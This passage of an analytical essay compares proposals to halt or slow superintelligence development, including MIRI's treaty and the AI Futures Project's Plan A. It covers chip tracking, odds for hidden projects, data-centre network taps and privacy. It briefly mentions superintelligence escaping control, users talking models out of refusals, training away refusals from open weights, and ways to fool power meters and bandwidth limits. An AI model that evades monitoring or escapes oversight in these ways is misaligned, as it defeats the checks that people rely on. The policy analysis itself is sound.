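The value of informants depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each member of a project independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. A project of 200 people then has a 98 per cent chance of being reported within the year, while a group of five has a chance of under 10 per cent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider the method simple and well tested, but uncertain to work because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Whistleblowers are therefore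 a good defence against a rogue company or a secret government laboratory, but a poor one against a few friends who trust each other.

### Nuclear secrets and secret patents

Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing nuclear weapons secret by default, including ideas that a private citizen works out independently. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 instead lets the government decide case by case whether to order a patent applicant not to disclose, publish or even use an invention that could affect national security. The government has issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography alone.

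The nuclear law is the closer model for what MIRI proposes. The patent law would cover very little AI research, because it applies only to people who tell the government what they have invented, and AI researchers often post their work online instead. But the nuclear law is more vulnerable to a legal challenge. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates freedom of speech, and the question remains open.

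The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium also helped nuclear secrecy, because it kept most leaks from being disastrous. Even so, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. AI chips are scarce now too, but the research that the treaty is most meant to suppress would make them unnecessary. Cryptography may be the more worrying comparison. The United States treated it as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, but strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

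In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher adds that private companies develop AI, that the same advances make it both more useful and more dangerous, and that many people do not yet see it as a threat. The world did agree to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but the market for them was only about $10 billion.

### Secrecy or openness

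Like MIRI, some critics of plans that rely on rules for large data centres think such rules are not enough. They expect that if researchers can still talk freely, somebody will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The transformer design became available to everyone because Google published it. These critics would therefore limit advanced knowledge to people with security clearances, after checks that they lead stable lives, are not extremists and would be hard to blackmail. Sharing it with anyone else would be a serious crime. China and the United States would each keep officials in the other's laboratories at all times.

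Opponents of secrecy, some of whom would make companies publish all their research, raise two main objections. First, voters and independent scientists need to know how AI systems work to judge whether they are safe, and secrecy would leave them less informed just when they have to make that judgement. Second, if somebody discovered an extremely efficient method, secrecy would leave it with the two governments best able to exploit it. Each could run it in a hidden facility without the other knowing. The agreement would then survive only if both were frightened enough to hold back even while suspecting that the other had not.

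One answer from supporters of secrecy is that it is better for two governments to have such a method than for the whole world to have it, though either would probably be a disaster, and that the main benefit of secrecy is delay. The disagreement seems to be largely about what the danger is. If any superintelligence would escape control, it matters little whose it is, and secrecy helps only by delaying it. If the danger is that small actors will misuse a tool that obeys them, secrecy does far more good because it keeps the tool from the five people, but it also gives two governments a monopoly on it.

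Secrecy may be hard to maintain. Scher points out that an important algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge, which a person can remember and take elsewhere. Leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, yet he suggests that open developers may be only several months behind.

### Plan S

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, also considers a complete shutdown. In July 2026 it published a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group recommends Plan A, which allows AI to progress slowly under supervision, but treats Plan S as a serious alternative. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* defines Plan S as a halt to all progress in frontier capabilities, intended to last at least a few years. Work might resume once researchers had learned to make AI reliably safe, built dependable lie detectors,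 or found ways to enhance human intelligence.

In the scenario's sketch of Plan S, all major countries ban AI research, which becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Progress becomes at least ten times slower. The table above shows that if gains would otherwise be threefold a year, a tenfold slowdown would make the training limits hold for about 42 years instead of four.

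One otherwise sympathetic reviewer of the scenario doubts that a taboo would be enough, and expects a tenfold slowdown to require "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance". A banned AI experiment can look like ordinary programming, whereas biologists can tell fairly easily whether a colleague is trying to clone a person. The reviewer also thinks governments could easily mistime the slowdown, because AI has to be good enough to do the monitoring but not yet so good that a slowdown comes too late. The expectation of intrusive surveillance is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it fits with Scher's list, much of which consists of ways to watch people work.

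Some supporters of a shutdown would rather destroy hardware than police research. Governments would scrap a large share of the world's AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories. If the agreement later collapsed, rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years. Factories are much easier to find than research, so this approach would probably require less surveillance of researchers. But it would also cause an enormous stock market crash, give up most of the benefits of AI and do nothing about models that already run on home computers. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips but decided against it because they think governments can monitor the chips and people can safely keep using existing AI.

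The AI Futures Project expects that a shutdown under Plan S would probably also break down eventually, and the longer everyone else had paused, the greater the advantage for anyone who had kept developing AI in secret.

### Whether the treaty would be less authoritarian than the alternative

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse several parts of their plan, including centralising chips, monitoring training and tracking researchers. They still think the plan carries less authoritarian risk than the present course. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, perhaps permanently. The treaty would prevent that and give societies time to work out how to govern superintelligence. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

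The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how likely an obedient superintelligence is. The same paper argues that developers are not on track to make one that obeys anybody. If that is right, the present course is much more likely to lead to extinction than to dictatorship, and the main justification for the treaty is preventing extinction. Readers who think superintelligence is far off will judge the treaty differently, because they would see it as imposing certain surveillance to prevent a speculative dictatorship.

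Baker and colleagues also warn that checking compliance with AI agreements could centralise information and power. Their main safeguards are to monitor only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and to require several parties to approve any enforcement. MIRI's draft includes something like the second safeguard but can't include the first, because it is meant to stop ideas that one person might test on a few machines. It also requires the agency to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Sharing this information between two governments might not reassure a Chinese or American dissident who works on machine learning.

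The treaty has no end date. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the others may still attack it if it then pursues superintelligence. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the restrictions for everyone, so either could keep them in force after the danger had passed. Outside experts could object, but the people best qualified to judge whether the danger had passed would be the researchers whose work the treaty restricted.

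## Plan A and the chance of a hidden AI project

The AI Futures Project would rather watch chips closely and leave researchers free to talk. *AI 2040* sets out its Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The plan is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments do not trust each other, so each must be able to check that the other is not training dangerous AI in secret. Most of the system is therefore designed to catch a state doing this, though it would also keep chips and new models away from small actors. Plan A includes an estimate of how likely a hidden project would be to succeed, which is unusual for such a proposal.

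### From the factory to the data centre

Monitoring would start at chip factories, which, according to Astral Codex Ten, would have to register with the government and admit inspectors. Companies that buy the chips would have to do the same, and would also need permission to resell them. Data centres would also have to register and show inspectors that they could withstand a serious cyberattack.

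The governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, the monitoring equipment would probably take one or two years to develop. Any site that trains AI would publish basic facts such as the size of its training runs, and would have to prove that it was running the code it claimed. Its outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for memory sticks. These measures would make it much harder for the five people to buy stolen weights, which is one of the routes open to them.

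Rodriguez and Cox (2026) discussed the plan with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it. According to their summary, the first round of verification hardware would cost under $10 billion, and each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent more. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify the results, with no world regulator.

Eventually, the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Simpler kill switches would be used until that software was ready. Each government could therefore stop the other's AI industry, and presumably a third country's as well. The plan also has a cruder deterrent called "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal failed, the data centres built under it would be destroyed, so that nobody could use the accumulated chips to race ahead. To make the threat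 credible, American computing capacity would move to places such as Mongolia, where China could easily bomb it, though investors would probably object.

### Publishing the research

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to ideas from MIRI's treaty. It would require AI companies to publish how they train their models and what values they try to give them, though customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo argues that this would let outsiders spot unsafe practices and let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders.

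Disclosure is also meant to slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery it has to share. When a reader objected that companies would underinvest in research, the AI Futures Project replied that this was the intention. But a company would still have a head start on its own discoveries, and some talented researchers would rather work where they can publish. According to another reader, one of the plan's authors has since agreed, on a podcast, that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

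The plan would instead let AI improve mainly through larger training runs, under a limit that the two governments would raise together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI had surpassed the top human experts. The plan favors progress through chips because a hidden project could use any published algorithm but would have to obtain more hardware physically.

Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 and replace them with open algorithms. A company with enough chips could use the published research to build something comparable to the leader's model. Plan A projects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. This would spread power among companies and governments, but it would not help a student who currently downloads a finished model. A later Astral Codex Ten post concedes that a less idealistic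 government could adopt the ban without the disclosure, a worry the blog did not raise when it introduced the plan.

### How many chips would escape

Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The figure is accurate, but it is close to the pessimistic end of a range. The project assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the diversion and the American search for it are competent. It estimates that China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 per cent interval, which normally leaves a one in ten chance that the share is higher. Kokotajlo's separate figure of about 99 per cent is the share of AI compute in data centres large enough to declare.

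Small percentages of the world's chips are still a lot of chips.

| | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| World total at the start of 2029, in the scenario | 200 million | 100% |
| Left over if trackers find 98.5% | 3 million | 1.5% |
| Authors' median for a Chinese diversion, before allowing for detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Hidden project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |

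The scenario's hidden project is only a third the size of the authors' median estimate of diversion. It would need only about as many chips as smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025, by one estimate.

A cluster of 32,000 H100-equivalents can complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. At that rate, 500,000 could complete one about 15 times as large in the same time. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a hidden project of this size could easily match their training compute. The paper's estimate is about whether it could go much further.

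### A one in ten chance

The authors estimate a roughly 10 per cent chance that a hidden AI project would reach top-expert-level AI undetected before 2040. To succeed, it would have to divert enough chips, stay hidden and progress fast enough.

The estimate depends mostly on compute. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, so the legal effort would have some 200 times as many chips as the hidden one. The estimate also gives a hidden project about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal. In the scenario, the hidden project seems to reach expert level only around 2043.

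The project would also struggle to get help from the expert-level AIs that companies legally sold, because the hosts would monitor how customers used them and notice AI research. The estimate therefore depends on somebody checking how people use hosted models, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that customers' conversations stay private. One reader notes that, by the plan's own account, a cheat could also disguise research as harmless traffic through the monitored systems.

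The chance of detecting a hidden project is harder to quantify. The AI Futures Project says that by 2040 it would be very confident that no hidden project existed, because of lie detectors and methods of checking AI work without exposing private data. Without these tools, it still thinks somebody would very probably find a project of this size, but it is less sure. One author gives such lie detectors only about a two-thirds chance of existing by then.

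Plan A says that its team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain. It is clearer that hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal started later than in the scenario, which starts it about a year before AI can take over the coding in AI research. Kokotajlo's median date for AI to automate AI research entirely is the end of 2028, but the scenario does not have its full machinery in place until 2030. If Kokotajlo is right and governments keep to that timetable, the 10 per cent figure is probably too low.

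It also seems to describe a single attempt. If the United States and China each ran a hidden project with an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 19 per cent.

The 10 per cent estimate may also be too high. Chips wear out, perhaps after about five years of heavy use, so a project that needed more than a decade would have to smuggle in replacements. Some readers also doubt that either government would cheat, since both would have signed the deal out of fear of AI. But a government that feared AI could still gain from agreeing to a low ceiling and secretly going a little above it.

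It is also unclear how much a successful hidden project would gain. A slightly better secret model would give its owner less of an advantage if everyone already had expert-level AI than if the world had stopped all progress. But Plan A would also fill the world with data centres and robots, and the model's owner might find a way to take control of them.

### If somebody finds a much better algorithm

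A crude calculation shows how much the estimate depends on algorithms. Suppose that the leading labs were one year's work away from expert-level AI when the deal began, and that the hidden project has a thirtieth of their compute. With no improvement in algorithms, it would need 30 years. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, it finishes after T years, where

(g^T − 1) / ln g = 30.

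| Yearly gain that reaches the project | Years to expert-level AI | Years if someone also publishes a tenfold improvement at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3 |
| 20% | 10 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Twofold | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Threefold | 3.2 | 1.3 |

In the paper's much more detailed model, a hidden project takes more than a decade. The simple version here produces that result only if the project's gains are less than about 20 per cent a year, while estimates of recent progress range from threefold to tenfold. Tripling the number of chips also cuts the ten years in the second row to under six.

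The hidden project would not benefit from every published advance. Some techniques work only in very large runs, and others depend on particular hardware or on huge collections of training exercises that are hard to copy. One participant in the discussion estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, publishing the research would help the project much less than it seems to.

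It is doubtful that regulators could slow down the rest. One critic imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. The American regulator has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle. By the time it suspects that the method also makes models smarter, European and American companies have copied it. The critic expects this kind of regulation to slow progress by no more than half. At half speed, yearly gains would fall from threefold to 1.7-fold. If the hidden project got all of those gains, it would need about five years.

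The last column is more worrying, and some supporters of secrecy expect a breakthrough at least that large. The authors reply that sudden improvements that work with little compute have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. They would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the search effort. It might, because from the mid-2030s the world would have millions of AIs as good as the best scientists. Some would presumably work on neuroscience, which one of the authors mentions as a possible source of such a breakthrough.

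A better algorithm would also make a project easier to hide, because the project would need fewer chips and less electricity. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a 30 per cent chance of staying hidden and a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time. Its chance of doing both would be 9 per cent. If a breakthrough raised each chance to 80 per cent, the combined chance would be 64 per cent. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a university's hardware can train a dangerous AI, a deal between distrustful countries becomes impossible, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers. This is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two.

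### If the deal falls apart

The authors put the chance that the deal dissolves or degrades significantly by 2040 at roughly 50 per cent, about five times the chance they give a successful hidden project. The precedents are not encouraging. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

Better chip tracking would not solve this. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger does not settle whether the United States or China keeps the lead. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance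 of happening.

A collapse could also leave the world worse off than before. Kokotajlo expects that by then there might be ten or even a hundred times as much compute, so a renewed race would go faster. The plan is therefore to destroy the new data centres, but each side would have to do so in the middle of a crisis, and the published research would remain available.

### What it means for small groups

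The 10 per cent estimate is about a government. Half a million H100s would cost $20 billion at the $40,000 each that Astral Codex Ten gives. With $1 million, the five people could buy 25, which is 20,000 times fewer. By the same crude formula, they would need 64 years to reach expert-level AI if algorithms improved by 20 per cent a year, and 12 years if they improved threefold a year. Unless somebody makes a very large breakthrough, a small group has almost no chance of training such an AI before 2040.

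But an attack on a waterworks does not require AI that beats every human expert. Suppose a model from a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, then after about four years 25 chips could train an equally capable model in 90 days. If algorithms improved by 20 per cent a year, reaching that point would take 39 years. Inspectors would be unlikely to find 25 chips in either case, so Plan A would protect the waterworks mainly by slowing down algorithms, guarding weights and ending new open releases.

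The five people could also ask a hosted model for help, and by the mid-2030s hosted models would be extremely capable. One reader points out that the plan sets a precise target for verifying compute, 99.99 per cent confidence that 99.9 per cent of it has been checked, but gives no comparable figure for how often users could talk a model out of refusing. For small actors, the missing figure probably matters more than the compute target.

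### Phones and laptops

Plan A would leave consumer hardware alone at first because phones and laptops are poorly suited to training AI models. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised training run reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world.

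If there are eight billion such devices, training the model would take 400 to 800 million of them. A government might conceivably conscript that many, but not in secret. The largest networks of computers hijacked by criminals have had tens of millions of machines. To train the same model on 20 million devices, criminals would need algorithms 20 to 40 times as efficient, or about two years' progress at the sixfold yearly rate. They would also need the owners not to notice their phones running hot for months.

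The authors expect a problem if production of consumer hardware approaches twice its present level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates and sooner in an AI-driven boom. Governments could respond without requiring anyone to have a licence to own a laptop. They could cap total production and let manufacturers trade permits, which would work like a tax on each device. Alternatively, manufacturers could redesign their chips so that they could not train AI, and sell as many of those as they liked.

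The redesign may be difficult because people will want phones that run AI, and running a model uses much of the same arithmetic as training one. Designers would probably have to restrict something other than arithmetic, such as how quickly devices can exchange data. The threshold depends on algorithms staying roughly as they are. If they became ten times as efficient, the same training run would take 0.5 to 1 per cent of the world's devices, and a cap on new production would not affect the billions of devices that people already own.

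## Whether Plan A would create a surveillance state

Under Plan A, a hidden project would get little help from legal AI, because the United States and China would be checking what the world's data centres did. This monitoring alarmed many readers. Much of what data centres do is answer people's requests, so a government that could see everything they do could see what almost everybody asked an AI to do. Several critics called this a global panopticon. Plan A's response is that the scrutiny is meant for companies, not their customers.

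### What the taps would carry

Data enters and leaves a data centre through optical fibres, and a network tap copies everything that passes through a fibre by splitting off some of the light. Plan A would install taps so that each government could confirm that the other's data centres were serving customers and not training a forbidden model. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critic on the forum LessWrong objects that governments would then have physical access to unencrypted requests and answers, which would make it technically trivial to read anything that anyone did with a hosted model.

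How much this matters depends on how much of life goes through AI, and Plan A predicts that nearly all of the economy will. People would use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. The critic therefore compares the taps to a law that gave the government physical access to every file on everyone's computer. The comparison is too strong for asking a chatbot for recipes in 2026, but it looks fair for the world Plan A describes, where the open-weight ban would remove the main alternative.

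The authors do plan to keep most everyday use private. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, sorts AI use by risk:

- AI that does AI research would run only in special research data centres, where a public database would record everything that went in or out.
- AI that builds robots, chips or chipmaking equipment, or does research relevant to engineered pandemics, would run in ordinary data centres, but the hosts would have to log what it did.
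- For everything else, including chatbots and most work in medicine, law and architecture, hosts could offer zero data retention. They would still run classifiers on requests and refuse some of them.

Guards would carry the logs of high-risk work to the research data centres for safety researchers to study. They would also carry some logs of everyday use by people without zero data retention, so researchers could read ordinary conversations.

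AI researchers would lose the most privacy. The public database would record everything that they, and any members of the public who bought computing time, did on the research clusters. MIRI's treaty would have officials occasionally interview such people, whereas under Plan A anyone could look up their experiments.

Only AIs behind the frontier could run with full zero data retention, so a person who wanted the best available AI to help with a lawsuit or a diagnosis would not have that guarantee.

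### One millionth of the world's compute

The critic reports that the plan caps how much compute may run under each privacy arrangement. The table's last column is a rough calculation of what each cap would provide. It assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, chips that run at a tenth of their rated speed, and agents that each produce 50 tokens a second.

| What the host keeps | Cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the total | What it could provide for a billion people |
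|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero data retention) | 100,000 | 0.0001% | About 3,000 words each per day |
| Probably nothing ("probabilistic" zero data retention) | 100 million | 0.1% | One agent each, working day and night |
| No guarantee | 100 billion | 99.9% | A thousand agents each |

The three caps total just over 100 billion, so the guaranteed share is almost exactly one millionth. That sounds like no privacy, and the critic calls the guarantees "quite thin".

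The share is misleading because these figures are ceilings and because it would take many years to build 100 billion H100-equivalents. In the scenario, the world has 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are doing AI research. If the same caps applied then, the two private arrangements could cover all of the other half. The private share would shrink as the world built more hardware, unless governments raised the caps.

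The amount of compute an activity uses is also a poor guide to how private it is. A conversation about a divorce uses very little, while a robot that watches a production line uses a great deal but handles nothing private. On the table's assumptions, a millionth of the world's compute would be enough for a billion people to each have a long written conversation with an AI every day. These would not be the most capable AIs, but people already confide in models that would be primitive by 2035 standards.

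The critic's objection is stronger for work delegated to AI. An agent that spends a whole day on somebody's business plan or election campaign produces over a thousand times as many tokens as a daily chat, and the guaranteed cap would support only about a million such agents worldwide. Plan A could therefore keep ordinary chats private, but not most of the work people delegated to AI, and it predicts that people will delegate nearly everything.

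"Probabilistic" presumably means that hosts would keep a random sample of conversations, so the value of the partial guarantee depends more on the fraction they keep than on the cap. If they kept one conversation in a thousand, someone who had ten a day would have a 97 per cent chance of having at least one kept within a year. If they kept one in a million, the chance would be 0.4 per cent.

### Who would enforce the privacy rules

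The critic's most serious complaint is that nothing forces governments to stick to zero data retention. Plan A has an elaborate deterrent against leaving the deal, but none for a country that stays in it and quietly starts storing people's conversations. The critic calls privacy a "completely detachable part of the plan" and expects governments to drop it.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that this was a fair point but applied to every other plan as well. He thinks surveillance would be worse if the AI companies kept racing, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained and regulated it. Only Plan S, the complete shutdown, could plausibly be less frightening in this respect.

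Another participant in the discussion thought this too hopeful. They argued that for any plan that spreads power, there is an otherwise identical plan that lets the people who carry it out keep the power, and that those people would always do better to choose it. One example is "Plan A without zero data retention".

The incentives of the two governments support that worry. The United States would have good reason to object if China secretly trained a forbidden model, but it would lose nothing if China read the conversations of Chinese citizens. China would likewise lose nothing if the United States did the same to Americans. Each side's auditors would watch for cheating that threatened their own country, which would not include the other government's surveillance of its own citizens.

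Some governments would care, however. One reader suggests that European governments would want to use European AI for state secrets and would insist on proof that the others were not listening. Ordinary customers could then use the same service. Companies might also compete on privacy, since they could hardly compete on intelligence under a common ceiling on capabilities. The critic doubts that Europe would offer its secure service to foreigners, and expects more from small firms that specialise in private AI. Both ideas depend on Plan A producing about ten strong companies in several countries, which is forecast but not required by the deal.

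It is also unclear who would decide which uses hosts must log. In the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping settle a dispute over a risky training method by shouting at each other on the phone until they agree to ban it. Generally, countries ban a practice if most of them consider it unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. The critic objects that treaties normally exist to replace such contests with a procedure. Kokotajlo answered that he and his coauthors had debated how much structure to impose and still preferred to leave it loose. If the same bargaining set the list of high-risk uses, any topic that Washington and Beijing both disliked could end up on it.

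### Chips and controlled medicines

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the talk of dystopia is wildly exaggerated. He compares Plan A's rules on chips to the American rules on controlled medicines such as the anxiety drug Xanax and the attention-disorder drug Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them must register with the government and admit inspectors, and the pharmacies must also show that they are secure against theft. These rules annoy doctors and patients a good deal and occasionally contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and people don't think the rules have ended freedom.

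By this reasoning, regulating chips should be even easier, because the industry has fewer factories, owned by bigger companies. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying their regulations are. A chip expert he consulted put the starting point at the 20th percentile. Chips would cost perhaps a few per cent more, but the general fall in computing prices would soon outweigh the increase.

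This analogy works well for factories and warehouses, where governments can track a dangerous product through a supply chain without following everyone who lives nearby. It works much less well for a data centre in use, because a tap there copies people's questions about their health, money and politics, while inspecting a box of Xanax reveals nothing a patient said. A closer comparison would be a rule requiring telephone exchanges to install equipment for copying calls. Alexander's list of the plan's rules leaves out the taps on inference, which the critic objects to most.

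Even the medicine rules become intrusive when they apply to customers. Alexander mentions that pharmacies enter every sale into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The database may well save lives, but it also lets a dentist see that a patient takes medication for anxiety.

Alexander separates the direct effect of a rule from the effects of enforcing it, using cocaine as his example. The ban led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and foreign drug cartels. Cocaine and Xanax are both controlled substances under American law, so the same legal framework can produce either a nuisance for pharmacists or a drug war. The outcome depends on how many people want the product badly enough to get it outside the licensed system. Few people want an AI chip at home, so Xanax is the better comparison for now. If ordinary graphics cards could train dangerous models, the cocaine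 comparison would start to fit.

### What governments and companies can see already

Alexander also argues that people already live with the surveillance they fear. A bank knows where its customer bought a $9.99 sandwich, and OpenAI's staff debated whether to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats to the police. He says the only likely way to get rid of such monitoring is to adopt something like Plan A, which calls for zero data retention in consumer AI.

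He may be right about everyday chat, if the guaranteed cap is as high as the rough calculation suggests. But it matters who does the monitoring. When the US government asks a company for someone's conversations, it could lie about its reasons, as one participant in the debate acknowledges, but the company might refuse or go to court. OpenAI can publish a count of such requests only because each one has to reach the company. An agency that tapped the traffic could read conversations without making any requests for OpenAI to count.

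Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and previously worked for the British government, objects more broadly that Plan A would equip the state for "deep repression and control". Whoever governed next would inherit its network taps and the power to shut down 90 per cent of training compute. The verification system would detect countries that broke the deal but do little to stop a government from abusing it. Krier adds that Plan A treats concentrating power as something AI companies do, while the worst horrors of the past came more often from states than from commerce. He would accept precautions against a narrow set of risks, including biological ones, but not an apparatus on this scale.

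The AI Futures Project answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that governments already have these powers. The US government can see what happens in American data centres if it wants to. The president can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, or block a model with export controls, as the temporary halt to Claude Fable had recently shown. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see what only the US government can see today. Officials would then find it harder to bully a company in secret, because outsiders could check whether its model was really more dangerous than its competitors'.

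This answer is only half convincing. A legal power that loses a president political support, and that a court may strike down, is weaker than equipment already running. One reader made roughly this point and called the authors' reply disingenuous. One author then agreed that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now, and that anyone who expects this to go badly should count it as "a genuine downside".

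Citizens also couldn't learn from the disclosure whether the police were reading their chats. Plan A would publish how companies train their models, but not which officials had looked at the taps or whose conversations they had read.

Publication would help against a different form of spying, in which a company or government secretly trains a model to inform on its users or push them towards certain views. Today an outsider could easily miss this. Under the transparency plan, American and Chinese monitors would track every step of training and publish most of it, so a hidden agenda would leave evidence in the records unless the two governments colluded. However, an author acknowledged in the discussion that most of the training data would stay in a database that no human could read directly, and that outsiders could fully audit it only with the help of AI.

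### Giving up the ban on open weights

Kokotajlo conceded to the critic that Plan A "would still work OK" without the open-weight ban and with a much larger fraction of inference under zero data retention. He thought even that version was better than any other proposal so far.

This would remove a good part of the privacy objection. Besides hobbyists, medium-sized companies can run open-weight models on servers they control, and some hosting firms use these models to sell AI services designed so that the firms cannot read what customers send. The critic compares this privacy to encryption, which protects even people who rarely need it. If only a few criminals encrypted their messages, using encryption would be suspicious, and nobody else would have the option when they needed it.

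Another reader replied that very few people use private AI now, and that governments will probably ban open weights anyway for fear of misuse. The critic agreed that the chance of powerful open-weight models surviving the next few years was "pretty low", but did not see that as a reason to stop defending them. Still, if a ban is likely with or without Plan A, it is a weaker argument against Plan A in particular.

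Most of the risk from this concession comes from small actors. A person with a model's finished weights can train away its refusals with far less compute than it would take to build an unrestricted model from published research. Plan A would therefore publish algorithms but not weights. One participant predicted that without the ban terrorists would engineer pandemics. One author replied that this would probably happen eventually, but "maybe that's OK", because the defences built in the scenario's early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes until a boom in robots made people less dependent on the biosphere.

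It is surprising that a supporter of the plan would accept this. The deal between the two governments could apparently survive without the ban, since each needs only proof that the other isn't training anything forbidden. The ban is largely meant to keep capable models away from groups like the five people. Without it, Plan A would still deny dangerous AI to states, but would rely on outmatching nearly everyone else.

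### How much the monitors need to see

Much of the dispute would go away if inspectors could confirm what a data centre was doing without reading anyone's conversations. Engineers can attempt this with several methods, which differ greatly in what they reveal.

The least intrusive method is to change the wiring. Training needs very fast links between racks of chips, while answering questions does not, so Plan A would remove those links from sites that only serve customers. A reader who studied the plan's technical proposals suggests also limiting each rack's remaining connection to ten megabytes a second, which should be enough for text. Sending one full update of a trillion-parameter model would then take more than a day, whereas ordinary training needs an update every few seconds. Inspectors would see how the cables run but learn nothing about the customers. However, developers have learned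 to compress updates heavily, as they did for Covenant-72B. The reader estimates that the limits might slow a cheat who used such methods only about tenfold, though nobody has tried these methods on a model as large as the leading ones.

Electricity meters reveal almost as little, but a cheat can fool them. The same reader had an AI model train a small neural network so that the chip's power use, plotted over time, traced the outline of a reclining man fairly well.

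AI companies could also report how they use their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote Plan A, propose that each company log every job with its type, user, model and chip-hours, and publish only the totals. The public might learn that a company used 20 per cent of its compute to make AI more capable and 51 per cent to serve customers. The example log records how many tokens a customer used but not what they said. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That may be good enough for pacing an industry, though 6 per cent of a leading company's compute is still a lot.

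#### Sealed records and spot checks

A tap does not have to store what it copies. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps that compute a hash of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and it is not practical to work backwards from it to the original. The check then works in stages:

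1. The taps record the hashes, while the data centre's operator keeps the data.
2. Later, an auditor picks some hashes at random and challenges the operator to produce the matching data.
3. The operator sends that data to a sealed environment with no outside connection, which evaluates it.
4. The auditor learns the result of the evaluation but does not see the data.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement and says it could distinguish training from inference and confirm that a site ran only approved models for permitted purposes. One way to check a sample is to rerun the request on the approved model and compare the answers.

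The sealed environment is the weak point, because neither side wants to trust a computer that the other has built. If the auditor builds it, the computer handles real conversations and might secretly transmit them. Shielding could reportedly hold such leaks to about a kilobit per second. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take some 250 years to leak out, which engineers find reassuring, but a compressed 1,000-word conversation would take about 16 seconds. The same limit could therefore let out two million conversations a year. If the operator builds the computer instead, the conversations stay inside, but the auditor can check only outward features, such as how much data and computation each answer needed.

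The same equipment might also restrain governments. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists claims that an automated checker or a trusted third party could verify from tapped traffic, including that nobody is using approved models for domestic mass surveillance. This would be a good safeguard if someone insisted on it, but the two governments with the most power to do so might themselves fail the check.

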